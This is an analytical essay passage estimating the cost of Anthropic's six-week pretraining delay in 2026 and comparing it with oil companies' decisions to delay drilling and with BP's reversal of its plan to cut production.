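At an 85% gross margin, $32 billion in lost sales means $27 billion in lost profit. That is 1.9% of Anthropic's market value of $1.42 trillion at the end of November, so the delay would have to lower the company's chance of ruin by 1.9 percentage points to break even.

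The true cost is probably much smaller, because the calculation assumes that all growth depends on the next model. Many customers are still finding uses for current models, and Anthropic can improve them through reinforcement learning without a new pretraining run. The delay also wouldn't affect sales until the new model's original launch date, probably months after January. By then growth may have slowed, as it did between the second and third quarters. If only a third of the growth depends on the new model and Anthropic makes up two of the six weeks, the loss on a $17 billion quarter falls to about $0.7 billion.

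The related steps could cost as much as the delay itself. If a finished model would have raised the third quarter's average weekly revenue of $1.3 billion by 10%, withholding it for four weeks to wait for better classifiers would cost Anthropic $0.5 billion in sales. Moving more than 100 people to safety work costs little in salaries, but it takes experienced researchers away from developing new models. Many of those who moved earlier will stay on safety work indefinitely, so this loss could continue long after pretraining begins.

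Some of the spending also protects Anthropic's property. A competitor that stole the next model's weights would get the result of years of research almost free, so even a company that cared only about profit would want to secure them before training began. Better alignment also has commercial value.

### Why the share price is a poor guide

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay and closed at $106.45, according to Ortutay. That added about $190 billion to the company's value, nearly 70 times the $2.8 billion loss in the upper-bound calculation. If the delay caused the rise, investors must have reassessed something much larger than six weeks of sales, such as the chance of a disaster or how much customers would trust the company.

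Anthropic's shares may have risen for other reasons. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay, so only its exact length and some of the related steps were new. AI stocks generally rose that day, with Alphabet up 7.4% and Micron up 6.7%. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. It also mentions a Reuters report that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which may have reminded investors how capable its models were.

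The S&P 500 rose only 0.65%, so the broader market explains little of Anthropic's gain. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to know how much they normally move in a day. The price does suggest that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious threat to Anthropic.

### Six weeks compared with a lead

Amodei estimates that American developers are usually a few months or less apart and lead China by no more than 6–12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12–23% of a 6–12 month lead over China. The delay therefore matters much more in competition with OpenAI and Google than with Chinese companies.

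The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of development in late 2026 produces about as much progress on these tasks as twelve weeks did in late 2025. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind kept releasing models every few weeks.

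The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It predicts this lead will be less than a month. A company with that plan would be foolish to delay for six weeks now, unless the delay set its progress back by far less than six weeks.

Delays of this length are common in the industry, even without a decision to be cautious:

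| Model | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra | Google announced it in December 2023 and released it in February 2024, after further safety checks | 9 weeks |
| xAI's Grok 3 | Elon Musk promised it by the end of 2024 and released it in February 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta postponed it from April 2025 to the autumn or later, because it had improved too little | At least 5 months |
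| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | Anthropic planned it for 2024 and never released it | No end |

Google, xAI and Anthropic all stayed near the frontier after their delays, Anthropic partly because it had other models to sell. In late 2024, when Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Opus would arrive "at some point", The Decoder reported his claim that the smaller and cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku already matched the previous Opus. Meta lost ground, but it delayed its model because the model was weak, so its case is little evidence of how much a delay harms a company with a good model.

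These cases suggest that a frontier developer can survive a delay of six or seven weeks, but they don't show that the delay costs it nothing. Companies usually postpone a model because it isn't ready to sell, so they lose little by waiting, whereas Anthropic says it could have started the run it postponed. The table also lists delays to releases, but Anthropic delayed the start of training and has announced no release date for the model. Ordinary delays may add to the six weeks.

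### Too little or too much

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but rejects a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed the third.

He also thinks Anthropic can make other companies safer if it stays in the lead. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies often then become more interested in the practice. This works best for the leading company, so a long pause would reduce Anthropic's influence as well as its revenue. Anthropic could use the same reasoning to argue against almost any pause that would threaten its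 lead.

One reader of StanislavKrym's forum post used rough numbers to illustrate the case against Anthropic stopping alone. The reader assumed an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If Anthropic stopped for good and its chance of being first fell to 10%, the overall chance would be 62%, so stopping would make the world less safe.

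Someone who accepts the same figures can consistently oppose a long halt and support a short delay. If a six-week delay lowered Anthropic's chance of winning from 50% to 48%, it would be worthwhile as long as the extra safety work raised the chance that Anthropic's own AI goes well from 80% to about 81%. But the figures assume that Anthropic would be much safer than its rivals and that stopping would persuade nobody else to stop, and critics dispute both assumptions.

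Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, focuses on the 14-day wait. Even if six more generations of models remain before the point of no return, and all progress stops during each wait, the waits add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, and he thinks it should stop altogether.

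The AI Futures Project welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks Anthropic should do far more. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and the government to use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China.

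The group also modelled how far each measure would push back dangerous capabilities. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and the two waiting periods apply to every advance from now on:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

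In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the January run with better methods than it would have had in November. If the estimate is even roughly right, Amodei exaggerates how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, and the less conspicuous 14-day wait is the larger concession.

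A delay of a few days would still be useful if Anthropic used the six weeks to make the model harder to steal. A developer can withdraw a dangerous model from customers, but it can't recover weights that someone has copied. The value of the delay therefore depends much more on the security work than on the lost time.

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic gave up any time or just had a natural gap between training runs. Anthropic had just released two frontier models, so the timing is consistent with a natural gap. But Anthropic disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a misleading statement could lead to lawsuits, so it would have taken a considerable risk if it had never planned to start training in November.

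Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic had reason to repair its reputation, since Nolan reports mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

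### Telling a costly delay from a cheap one

The cost of a delay is the difference between what happened and what the company would otherwise have done. Outsiders can see part of what happened but almost nothing of the alternative, so they would need some of Anthropic's internal records to estimate the cost.

| Evidence | If the delay was costly | If it was cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Training plan from before the decision | The run was due to start in November | The run was already likely to slip |
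| Chips and data centres for the run | Ready in November | Not ready until January |
| Use of compute during the delay | Less research on capabilities | The same research in smaller runs |
| Transferred staff | They stay on safety work | They return when pretraining starts |
| Launch of the new model | About six weeks later than planned | Close to the planned date |

The training plan and the chips' delivery dates are the most important evidence of whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. If the chips for the next run were late, Anthropic lost nothing by promising to wait for them. If the chips were ready, usage records would show whether they sat idle, served customers or were used to continue the same research under another name. The plan is good evidence only if it was written before Anthropic considered the delay, because managers could later have chosen a start date that made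 their sacrifice look larger.

No single record is enough to show what the delay cost Anthropic. A company could keep all its chips busy and still lose a great deal if the chips were doing less valuable work. The new model could also launch on time because researchers found a better method during the delay, even though the delay was costly when Anthropic decided on it.

Public information will help only a little in checking whether the delay happened. As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish quarterly results, but a six-week delay that straddles two quarters would be hard to find in them. An unusually long gap before the next model could have many causes. Anthropic argued in June that developers must be able to check one another's pauses and wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to Quartz (2026), which makes its own delay hard to check too.

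Embedded evaluators are the most promising solution. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. They could compare the original plan with the records of compute use and publish a range for the number of weeks lost, without revealing how the model works. METR could also repeat its estimate of Anthropic's pace for the period of the delay. If the company improved its models as quickly as before, the delay probably did not set it back much.

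The evaluators would need hard data as well as staff impressions. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. Redwood Research complained that outsiders could not tell what this figure meant or how seriously Anthropic took it. A claim that the company lost six weeks would have the same weakness if it rested only on employees' estimates.

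Evaluators could also check why the delay ends. Before January, Anthropic could give them the security and alignment standard it wants to reach. They could then report whether pretraining began because the company had met the standard or because the six weeks were over.

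## Oil drilling in the United States: waiting, debt and investor pressure

The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and it is too early to know their full cost. Oil companies have been deciding for decades whether to drill a well now or later, and economists have compared thousands of these decisions with the most profitable choice. Drillers often have good financial reasons to wait, but a deadline or heavy debt can make them drill too soon.

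### Why a profitable well can be worth delaying

A company that drills an oil well cannot recover most of the money if the price of oil then collapses. Ben Bernanke showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that a firm facing such a decision has to weigh the extra income from starting early against the information it would gain by waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which compares a chance to invest with a stock option, the right but not the duty to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests early, like someone who uses the option early, gives up the chance to see what happens before deciding.

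Suppose that a well costs 100 and will prove to be worth either 130 or 80, with equal odds, and that the company will know which in a year. The well is worth 105 on average, so drilling now gains 5. If the company waits, it can drill only after good news. It then gains 30 half of the time and nothing otherwise, or 15 on average. That gain comes a year later, so at a discount rate of 10% it is worth less today:

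gain from waiting = 50% × (130 − 100) ÷ 1.10 = 13.6

The company is better off by 8.6 if it leaves a profitable well undrilled for a year. This difference is the option value of waiting, and the table shows how it changes with the circumstances.

| Version of the example | Gain from drilling now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original, worth 130 or 80 | 5 | 13.6 |
| More uncertain, worth 140 or 70 | 5 | 18.2 |
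| Milder bad outcome, worth 130 or 98 | 14 | 13.6 |
| Right to drill lapses within the year | 5 | 0 |

Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable because a company that waits can profit from the good outcome and avoid the bad one. The decision to wait depends mostly on the size of the possible loss. A higher profit in the good outcome raises the value of waiting almost as much as the value of drilling now, but a smaller loss in the bad outcome helps only a company that drills now. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle". If the company would roughly break even in the bad outcome, it has no reason to wait.

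If a company's right to drill will expire before new information arrives, waiting is worth nothing and the company should drill at once. The deadline doesn't change the company's estimate of the well or the chance that the well will lose money.

### Texas drillers and the volatility of oil prices

The theory predicts that companies will drill less when the future price of oil becomes less certain, even if they expect the same price on average. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, tested this on drilling in Texas before the shale boom. He measured uncertainty using the prices of options on oil futures, which are contracts to buy or sell oil at a later date, because traders pay more for these options when they expect larger swings in the oil price.

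Kellogg built a model in which each company chooses the best time to drill, then compared its predictions with what companies did. When expected oil price volatility rose, drilling fell by about as much as the model predicted. A company that ignored changes in volatility would have lost an economically significant amount. Traders' expectations of volatility explained drilling better than past price swings did, which suggests that companies were looking ahead.

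These results matter for AI because they show that profit-seeking companies can put off investment without a law, an agreement or concern for the public. But the oil companies were uncertain about a price they could look up every day, while an AI developer that is uncertain about the safety of its next model has no comparable measure to check.

### Leases about to expire

An American oil or gas company usually leases the right to drill from whoever owns the minerals. The company typically has three to ten years to drill a producing well before the lease expires. Once it has one, it keeps the lease for as long as the well produces and can drill more wells there whenever it likes.

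In *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024) studied these deadlines in the Haynesville Shale, a gas-rich rock formation in Louisiana. State rules there combine small leases into units of about a square mile, and one well is enough to keep every current lease in the unit from expiring. Companies had drilled in 712 of the 1,226 units in the study, and the first well often came in the last few months before the first lease was due to expire.

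Some leases let the company pay for an extension, usually of two years. In units where the first lease to expire had such a clause, the rush to drill before the original deadline was smaller, and a larger one came two years later. This is strong evidence that companies were responding to the deadline. Gas prices are a much weaker explanation, because they peaked in early 2008, about two years before drilling did.

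In 74% of the units with any drilling, companies had drilled only one well. Many still had only one in 2017, years after the rush. If the first well had been a good investment for its gas alone, companies would probably have drilled more wells in the same unit. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimate that some wells had negative expected profits, especially those that companies drilled just before they would have lost a lot of land.

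A company can have good reason to drill such a well. Suppose the well costs $10 million, close to the average in the study, and will produce gas worth $9 million to the company. The company loses $1 million on the well itself. But if the right to drill more wells there later is worth $3 million, the company still gains $2 million overall.

The deadlines also did some good by speeding up the first well. Landowners receive a royalty, often 25% of revenue, which makes companies delay wells that would benefit the company and the landowner combined. The deadline recovered an average of 7.3% of the value lost to a 25% royalty. Deadlines can therefore help when companies would otherwise wait too long. AI developers are probably biased toward moving too soon, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, so pressure to finish by a certain date would make their decisions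 worse.

### Indebted companies that start too early

Debt can hurry a company even when its lease is secure. After the price of oil collapsed in late 2014, oil for later delivery became much more expensive than oil for immediate sale. In February 2015, the price for delivery in six months was 11% higher. A company that had drilled a shale well but not yet completed it (fractured the rock so that oil can flow) could profit by agreeing to sell the oil later at the higher price and leaving it in the ground until then, at almost no cost. A shale well produces the most oil in its first month, so its value depended heavily on when it started producing.

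In *Drilling and Debt*, Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2017) used this episode to compare heavily indebted companies with others. They had data on 3,557 wells, and the version they published in 2020 covers 69 companies. They estimate that a one-month delay would have raised the value of a typical well by about 5%. In an earlier draft, they put the gain at 10% for a three-month delay and 16% for six months.

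The most indebted fifth of companies nevertheless started production about a month earlier than the others, after allowing for how the two groups had behaved before the price collapse. Each early start cost about $124,000. Across all the wells in the study, the average company's shares lost about 1.2% of their value.

A need for cash does not seem to explain why these companies completed wells. Completing a well cost about $3.5 million and brought in at most $350,000 a month, and because output falls quickly, a company needed at least 20 months to recover the money. The companies also had enough cash and unused credit to avoid immediate trouble.

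Gilje and colleagues found a better explanation in the companies' loans. Banks lend against the value of a company's wells, renegotiate the loans on dates set in advance, and value a producing well more than an unfinished one. Highly indebted companies completed 145% more wells in the month before a renegotiation than in the month after it, compared with 63% more for companies with little debt. The wells that highly indebted companies completed before a renegotiation also produced 43% more oil a day than those they completed afterwards. By completing wells early, these companies raised the value of their collateral by an estimated 7–14%.

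Companies choose how much to borrow, so the indebted ones may have differed from the others in more than their debt. But it is hard to think of another difference that would explain why they hurried to drill just before a meeting with the bank. Hurrying may even have served their shareholders well, if easier access to credit was worth more than the value lost on the wells.

A need for cash may still explain why companies kept pumping oil from wells they had already completed. Ailworth, Gold and Puko (2015) reported in *Deep Debt Keeps Oil Firms Pumping* that American oil and gas companies had increased their borrowing by 55% since 2010, to almost $200 billion. The companies planned to keep pumping with oil below $50 a barrel, partly because they needed to service that debt.

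An AI company with large debts could face both kinds of pressure. It might release a model early because it needs the revenue. It might also release one early, even at a loss, just before raising money, because a lender can judge a product on sale more easily than one still in safety tests. A company is therefore more likely to maintain a pause if it has arranged its financing beforehand.

### Investor pressure after 2020

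In April 2020, when the pandemic had destroyed much of the demand for fuel, the price of American crude oil briefly fell below zero. The oil-services company Baker Hughes counted 683 rigs drilling for oil in the United States in mid-March 2020 and 172 in mid-August. The price recovered to its earlier level within a year and passed $100 a barrel after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but Baker Hughes counted only 524 oil rigs in mid-March 2022.

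The table uses approximate figures from the US Energy Information Administration.

| Year | Average price, $ a barrel | US crude oil output, million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 65 | 10.9 |
| 2019 | 57 | 12.3 |
| 2020 | 39 | 11.3 |
| 2021 | 68 | 11.3 |
| 2022 | 95 | 11.9 |
| 2023 | 78 | 12.9 |

US oil output grew by about 17% in 2018, when the price averaged $65 a barrel, but by less than 6% in 2022, when the price averaged $95. Output in 2022 was still lower than in 2019.

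In March 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked oil and gas executives why publicly traded producers were restraining growth. Of those surveyed, 59% said the main reason was investor pressure to maintain capital discipline, which means returning cash to shareholders instead of spending it on growth (Dallas Fed, 2022). Another 11% named environmental, social and governance issues, which include climate policy. Only 6% blamed government regulation, as the research institute IEEFA (2022) pointed out.

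The oil price was high enough to justify drilling. It averaged $103 a barrel during the survey, while companies needed an average of $56 to profit from a new well, and large companies needed only $49. Of the executives surveyed, 29% thought a return to growth at publicly traded companies would not depend on the oil price.

One executive said that investors had put huge sums into shale and found very little value left when prices fell, and that they no longer trusted the managers who had spent their money on growth. Another expected companies to spend more as their cash flow improved, but did not expect them to borrow or raise capital to increase production the way they had during the boom.

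Most of the executives were describing companies other than their own, since the survey also included private producers and firms that supply drilling services, and they may have been repeating a popular explanation. Some instead blamed shortages of workers, pipe and sand, and one thought publicly traded companies were holding back because the market expected the oil price to fall. In a survey by the Kansas City Fed, which covers a neighbouring region, companies ranked difficulty finding workers ahead of investor pressure.

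The difference between large and small companies supports the investor explanation. Half of the large companies planned to increase output by 5% or less, and a quarter planned no growth. The median planned increase was 6% for large companies and 15% for small ones, even though small companies needed a higher oil price to make a profit. Shortages affected both groups, but large companies are more likely to have public shareholders. The evidence is limited because only 20 large companies answered and a small company can grow quickly by adding a few wells.

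Capital discipline slowed these companies' growth but did not stop it. In the first quarter of 2022, 54% of the firms in the Dallas Fed survey increased their capital expenditure and only 8% reduced it, though some of the extra money covered higher prices for equipment and labour.

Shareholders may gain from restraint in another way. If every producer expands, the price of oil falls and all of them earn less on each barrel. A fund that owns shares in several producers has a reason to want them all to hold back, even if each one could profit by drilling more. Many funds also own shares in several companies in the AI industry, but they have less reason to want restraint as long as they expect one developer to win most of the market and do not know which.

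Shale investors also demanded capital discipline only after they had lost a great deal of money. AI investors have not been through a comparable crash. Their cool reaction to Meta's spending plans in October 2026 resembles an early form of that demand, but it concerned the cost of data centres and had little to do with the danger of the models.

### The oil shock of 2026

A sharp rise in oil prices tested the industry's restraint again in 2026. In December 2025, oil cost about $59 a barrel, less than most companies needed to drill a new well profitably, and activity was edging lower according to the Dallas Fed (2025) survey. Then a war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and by mid-March oil was near $95.

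Companies needed an average of $66 a barrel to drill profitably, but the Dallas Fed (2026) survey that month found that half had not changed the number of wells they planned for the year. The share was 69% among large companies and 38% among small ones. Only 34 companies answered this question, 13 of them large. One executive's company had gone from no planned wells to six.

Much of this caution fits the theory of waiting. On average, executives expected oil to fall to $74 by the end of the year, but their forecasts ranged from $50 to $135. A well takes months to start producing, so a company that decided to drill in March would sell its oil at the later price. Large companies needed $59 a barrel on average to break even. They would earn $36 a barrel at $95 but only $15 at $74, and they would lose $9 at $50. Kunal Patel, an economist at the Dallas Fed, said that larger producers typically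 need prices to hold for two to three months before they change their plans, according to Mining Weekly (2026).

By June, prices had stayed high for about that long, and companies had begun to respond. In the next Dallas Fed (2026) survey, 49% of firms reported higher capital expenditure than in the previous quarter. But they were reluctant to make longer commitments. About 10% of producers had raised their expected spending for the following year, 10% had lowered it and the rest had left it unchanged. Executives most often expected US output to grow by 0.25–0.5 million barrels a day in 2027, only about 2–4% of current output, even if oil cost $100–150 a barrel. One executive wanted only wells that would make money at $50 a barrel.

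In August, Nguyen reported in *U.S. shale majors cut spending despite higher oil prices* (2026) that large shale companies were reducing their budgets. Two months later, *Trump and an oil shock aren't enough for Texan drillers* (McDonnell, 2026) quoted the head of a leading company in the Permian Basin, the largest American oilfield, who said that following President Trump's call to "drill, baby, drill" would mean to "drill as much as you can to commit economic suicide".

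By then the oil price had been high for much longer than two to three months, so uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain why companies held back on drilling. Investor pressure probably also contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of uncertainty. Executives still expected peace to bring the price down, and shareholders who fear lower prices will also prefer cash to new wells.

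A September study by the accounting firm EY (2026) found that American oil and gas producers had reached record output while investing more selectively, because they were getting more out of the assets they already had. An AI company whose investors made it buy fewer chips could similarly keep improving its models through better methods. Capital discipline in AI might therefore slow data centre construction a great deal but slow the development of dangerous capabilities much less.

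### Where AI training differs

Drillers wait when the oil will still be theirs later and their owners prefer cash to growth, but they hurry when a lease is about to expire or a bank is about to value their wells. An AI developer can arrange its finances to avoid some of this pressure, but it has nothing like an oil lease to protect its market while it pauses.

*Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* examines the additional wells that companies drill on land where a first well has already secured their drilling rights. Another company's drilling nearby does not reduce the value of these wells, and there is little advantage in going first. A company may gain by waiting for its neighbours to drill, because their results reveal more about the rock.

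In older, conventional oilfields, oil flows through the rock, so a neighbour can drain it from under someone else's land. American law traditionally gave the oil to whoever pumped it, so landowners in the early twentieth century raced to drill. They wasted a great deal of oil and money until states began to limit production and encourage owners to run fields jointly. A shale well mostly drains the rock close to it, which removes much of the reason to race. AI developers are more like the early landowners than shale drillers, because a rival can win their customers while they wait.

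The example of the well can include such a rival. Let q be the chance that the rival takes the whole deposit during the year of waiting:

gain from waiting = 13.6 × (1 − q)

Drilling now still gains 5, so waiting is better as long as q is below about 63%. Only severe competition would therefore make drilling now the better choice. A rival is very unlikely to take an AI developer's whole market during a six-week pause, but it might well do so over several years.

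The calculation overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that the company is certain to learn what the well is worth. Suppose instead that the company might not learn this within the year, and would then drill without knowing. With no rival, a 5% chance of learning the well's value is enough to make waiting as good as drilling now. If a rival has a 20% chance of taking the deposit, the company needs about a 19% chance. Similarly, an AI developer facing stronger competition needs to learn more from a pause to justify it.

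A driller can learn next year's oil price just by waiting, but an AI developer has to do research to learn whether its safeguards work. Some of that research may require the model whose training the developer has postponed. Waiting also costs the developer more, because its chips lose value and its computing bills continue, while leaving oil in the ground costs almost nothing.

The most important difference is who suffers if the investment goes badly. A company that drills too early mostly loses its own money. If the bad outcome in the example also cost other people 50, drilling now would still gain the company 5 on average, but society would lose 20. If the company could wait, it would do so for its own profit and also avoid the harm to others, but it would drill at once if a rival or a deadline made waiting worthless.

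## BP's plan to produce less oil and its reversal

Shale producers held back production because their investors asked them to. BP, one of the largest listed oil companies, publicly promised in August 2020 to produce much less oil and gas by 2030, partly because of climate change. It weakened the promise in February 2023 and dropped it two years later. BP's shareholders could replace its board, and its rivals had promised less, so the case tests how long an ordinary company can hold back mostly alone.

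### The promise of August 2020

BP planned to cut its output by 40%, from 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2019 to about 1.5 million in 2030. These figures include gas, converted to barrels of oil by its energy content. BP's *Form 6-K* (2020), which filed the announcement with the US securities regulator, also ruled out exploration in new countries. BP planned to raise its annual spending on low-carbon energy, such as wind, solar, biofuels and hydrogen, from about $0.5 billion to $3–4 billion by 2025 and $5 billion by 2030.

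The chairman, Helge Lund, argued that technology, public expectations and consumers' preferences were moving energy markets towards low-carbon sources. The chief executive, Bernard Looney, called the decade critical for fighting climate change. Neither described the plan as a sacrifice, and BP told investors to expect profitable growth. The promise to produce less oil therefore rested partly on a forecast that oil would become a worse business.

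BP's plan was also cheap when the company announced it, because the pandemic had pushed down the oil price. BP was short of money at the time. Argus Media reported that it halved its dividend the same day, having already announced 10,000 job cuts and issued almost $12 billion of hybrid bonds, which count as equity instead of debt. A company that gave up a million barrels a day, each costing $35 to produce, would forgo $1.5 billion a year in pre-tax profit at $39 a barrel, the average price of American crude in 2020. At the 2022 average of $95, it would forgo $22 billion.

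### Two retreats

The table compares BP's three plans. The 2023 figure for low-carbon spending also includes shops at petrol stations.

| | August 2020 | February 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2030, million barrels a day | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3–2.5 |
| Change from 2019 | −40% | −25% | −4% to −12% |
| Total capital expenditure, $ billion a year | 14–16 | 14–18 | 13–15 |
| Low-carbon and related spending, $ billion a year | 5 in 2030 | 7–9 in 2030 | 1.5–2 |

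In February 2023, Looney said the pandemic and Russia's attack on Ukraine had shown that the world needed energy to be secure and affordable as well as cleaner. BP (2023) planned to invest up to $8 billion more in oil and gas by 2030, and up to $8 billion more in its "transition" businesses. It also expected to keep some oil fields for longer because they had become more reliable and profitable. It had just reported a profit of $28 billion for 2022, and it raised the oil price it assumed in its plans from $60 to $70 a barrel.

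The new target lasted less than two years. BP's output rose in both 2022 and 2023, according to S&P Global (2024), while its official plan was still to reduce it. In October 2024, Offshore Engineer's *BP Scraps 2030 Production Target as It Scales Back Energy Transition Strategy* (2024) reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BP had abandoned the target to regain investors' confidence.

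Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, confirmed the reversal on 26 February 2025. In *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP raised its planned oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year, five to seven times its planned investment in transition businesses. It dropped its 2020 aims but kept a target for emissions from its own operations, which does not limit how much oil it sells. Auchincloss said BP had gone "too far, too fast", according to Riviera. He blamed the pandemic, the war, a recession and changed attitudes among governments and markets.

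### Returns and the share price

BP's shares lagged well behind those of its rivals while the promise was in force. City AM's *Elliott takes up £3.8bn stake in BP* reported that BP's had risen 1.2% over the five years to February 2025, compared with 37% for Shell's and 41% for Chevron's. Two months later, Nyaga (2025) found in *BP share price continues to underperform* that BP's had gained about 60% in five years, while Shell's and ExxonMobil's had more than doubled. The figures for BP differ because Nyaga's five years began near the bottom of the pandemic crash and City AM's began just before it.

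BP's promise to produce less oil can't explain all of its underperformance. *New oil and gas investment will worsen BP's performance woes*, by ACCR, a shareholder group that campaigns on climate, reports that BP's returns, including dividends, had trailed its peers' over three, five, ten and 15 years. The 15-year period began around the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an explosion on a rig drilling for BP killed 11 workers. In late 2026, BP still owed $5.94 billion for the disaster.

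Low returns on the alternatives to oil are a better explanation for the years after 2020. In 2023 BP expected renewable power projects to return 6–8% a year before any effect of borrowing. In 2025 it expected more than 15% from new oil and gas. BP also estimated in 2023 that the extra $8 billion for oil and gas would add $3–4 billion to its 2030 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, while the extra $8 billion for transition businesses would add $2 billion.

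The renewable projects also ran into technical problems and higher costs, according to Reuters' *BP’s Green Failure Offers Big Oil a Lesson in Moderation* (2025). Fortune wrote that BP had less oil and gas to sell just as they became highly profitable again.

By 2025, BP's return on capital had reached about 14%, which compared favourably with ExxonMobil's and Chevron's, according to Edison's *Closing the gap*. That figure probably overstates BP's performance, because writing down a bad investment reduces the capital against which a company measures its profit and so makes later returns look better.

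### Elliott's campaign

Elliott Management is an American hedge fund known for activist investing, which means buying a stake in a struggling company and pressing its managers to change course. It began building a stake in BP in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Elliott pushes big cost cuts at BP to preserve its independence* (2025), and held nearly 5% of the company when the stake became public in February 2025.

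Elliott held this stake through equity swaps, contracts that pay an investor as if it owned the shares. The swaps carried no votes, according to a source quoted by Baird Maritime, so Elliott had to win over other shareholders. McFarlane and Nasralla (2025) reported in *Activist Elliott meets BP investors to discuss more changes, sources say* that Elliott had talked with them and wanted BP to leave renewable power generation completely.

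Reuters' *Elliott pushes BP for 40% boost in free cash flow* (2025) reported that Elliott wanted BP to put cash ahead of growth in oil and gas and to produce $20 billion of free cash flow a year by 2027. BP's own plan implied about $14 billion. To close the gap, Elliott wanted annual spending of around $12 billion, which was below the bottom of BP's new range.

In April 2025, Lund announced that he would step down as chairman, and he faced a large protest vote at that month's annual meeting. JPT's *BP ousts strategy chief* reported that BP's head of strategy left later that year. Elliott's campaign worked without votes of its own because other shareholders could vote out BP's board, a power that Anthropic's public shareholders lack.

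### BP at the end of 2026

BP's chief executive, Auchincloss, resigned unexpectedly in December 2025, and Meg O'Neill took over in April 2026 (Axios, *BP removes board chair, citing "conduct" concerns*, 2026). In May the board removed the chairman, Albert Manifold, who had succeeded Lund and whom Elliott had backed (Daily Maverick, 2026). Manifold disputed the allegations about his behaviour.

The war with Iran then brought BP a windfall. In the third quarter its profit almost quadrupled from a year earlier to $8.46 billion, which Offshore Engineer's *BP Posts Five-Year Profit High as Iran War Fuels Energy Windfall* (2026) attributed to higher energy prices and refining margins. BP cut its net debt to $13.9 billion, meeting its 2027 target a year early. It also wrote down its assets by about $4 billion, mostly in solar and offshore wind, according to Morningstar's *BP Slashes Net Debt as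 Earnings Soar* (2026).

BP has limited its spending on oil despite high prices. Edison's *Is bp moving faster or slower than its European peers?* reported that the company planned capital expenditure of $13–13.5 billion for 2026, down from $14.5 billion in 2025. O'Neill has also put BP's British North Sea fields up for sale. She will present her strategy on 15 December, and some shareholders are still waiting for evidence that BP's oil and gas spending will earn enough, according to ACCR's *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline*.

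### Which causes the evidence supports

Higher oil prices best explain the first retreat. BP made it right after a year of very high profits and raised its price forecast at the same time. Elliott had not started building its stake, and Looney, who had made the promise, was still in charge.

High oil prices explain the second retreat less well. BP had kept part of its promise after a record 2022, but it dropped the rest in early 2025, when oil was much cheaper and the company had just reported that its annual profit had fallen by more than a third. Disappointing returns on low-carbon projects and a lagging share price fit this timing much better.

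Shareholder pressure clearly contributed to the reversal, but Elliott did not start it. According to BP (2025), the board had examined its strategy at every meeting over the previous year, and BP had reportedly abandoned the output target four months before Elliott's stake became public. Managers may already have known or feared that an activist was buying shares. Elliott's influence is clearer in what followed, especially the pressure for deeper spending cuts and new leadership.

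The change of chief executive is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Looney began the retreat himself, and his successor, Auchincloss, said in February 2024 that BP's "destination remains unchanged". A chief executive more attached to the plan might have kept to it longer, but would have faced the same returns and shareholders.

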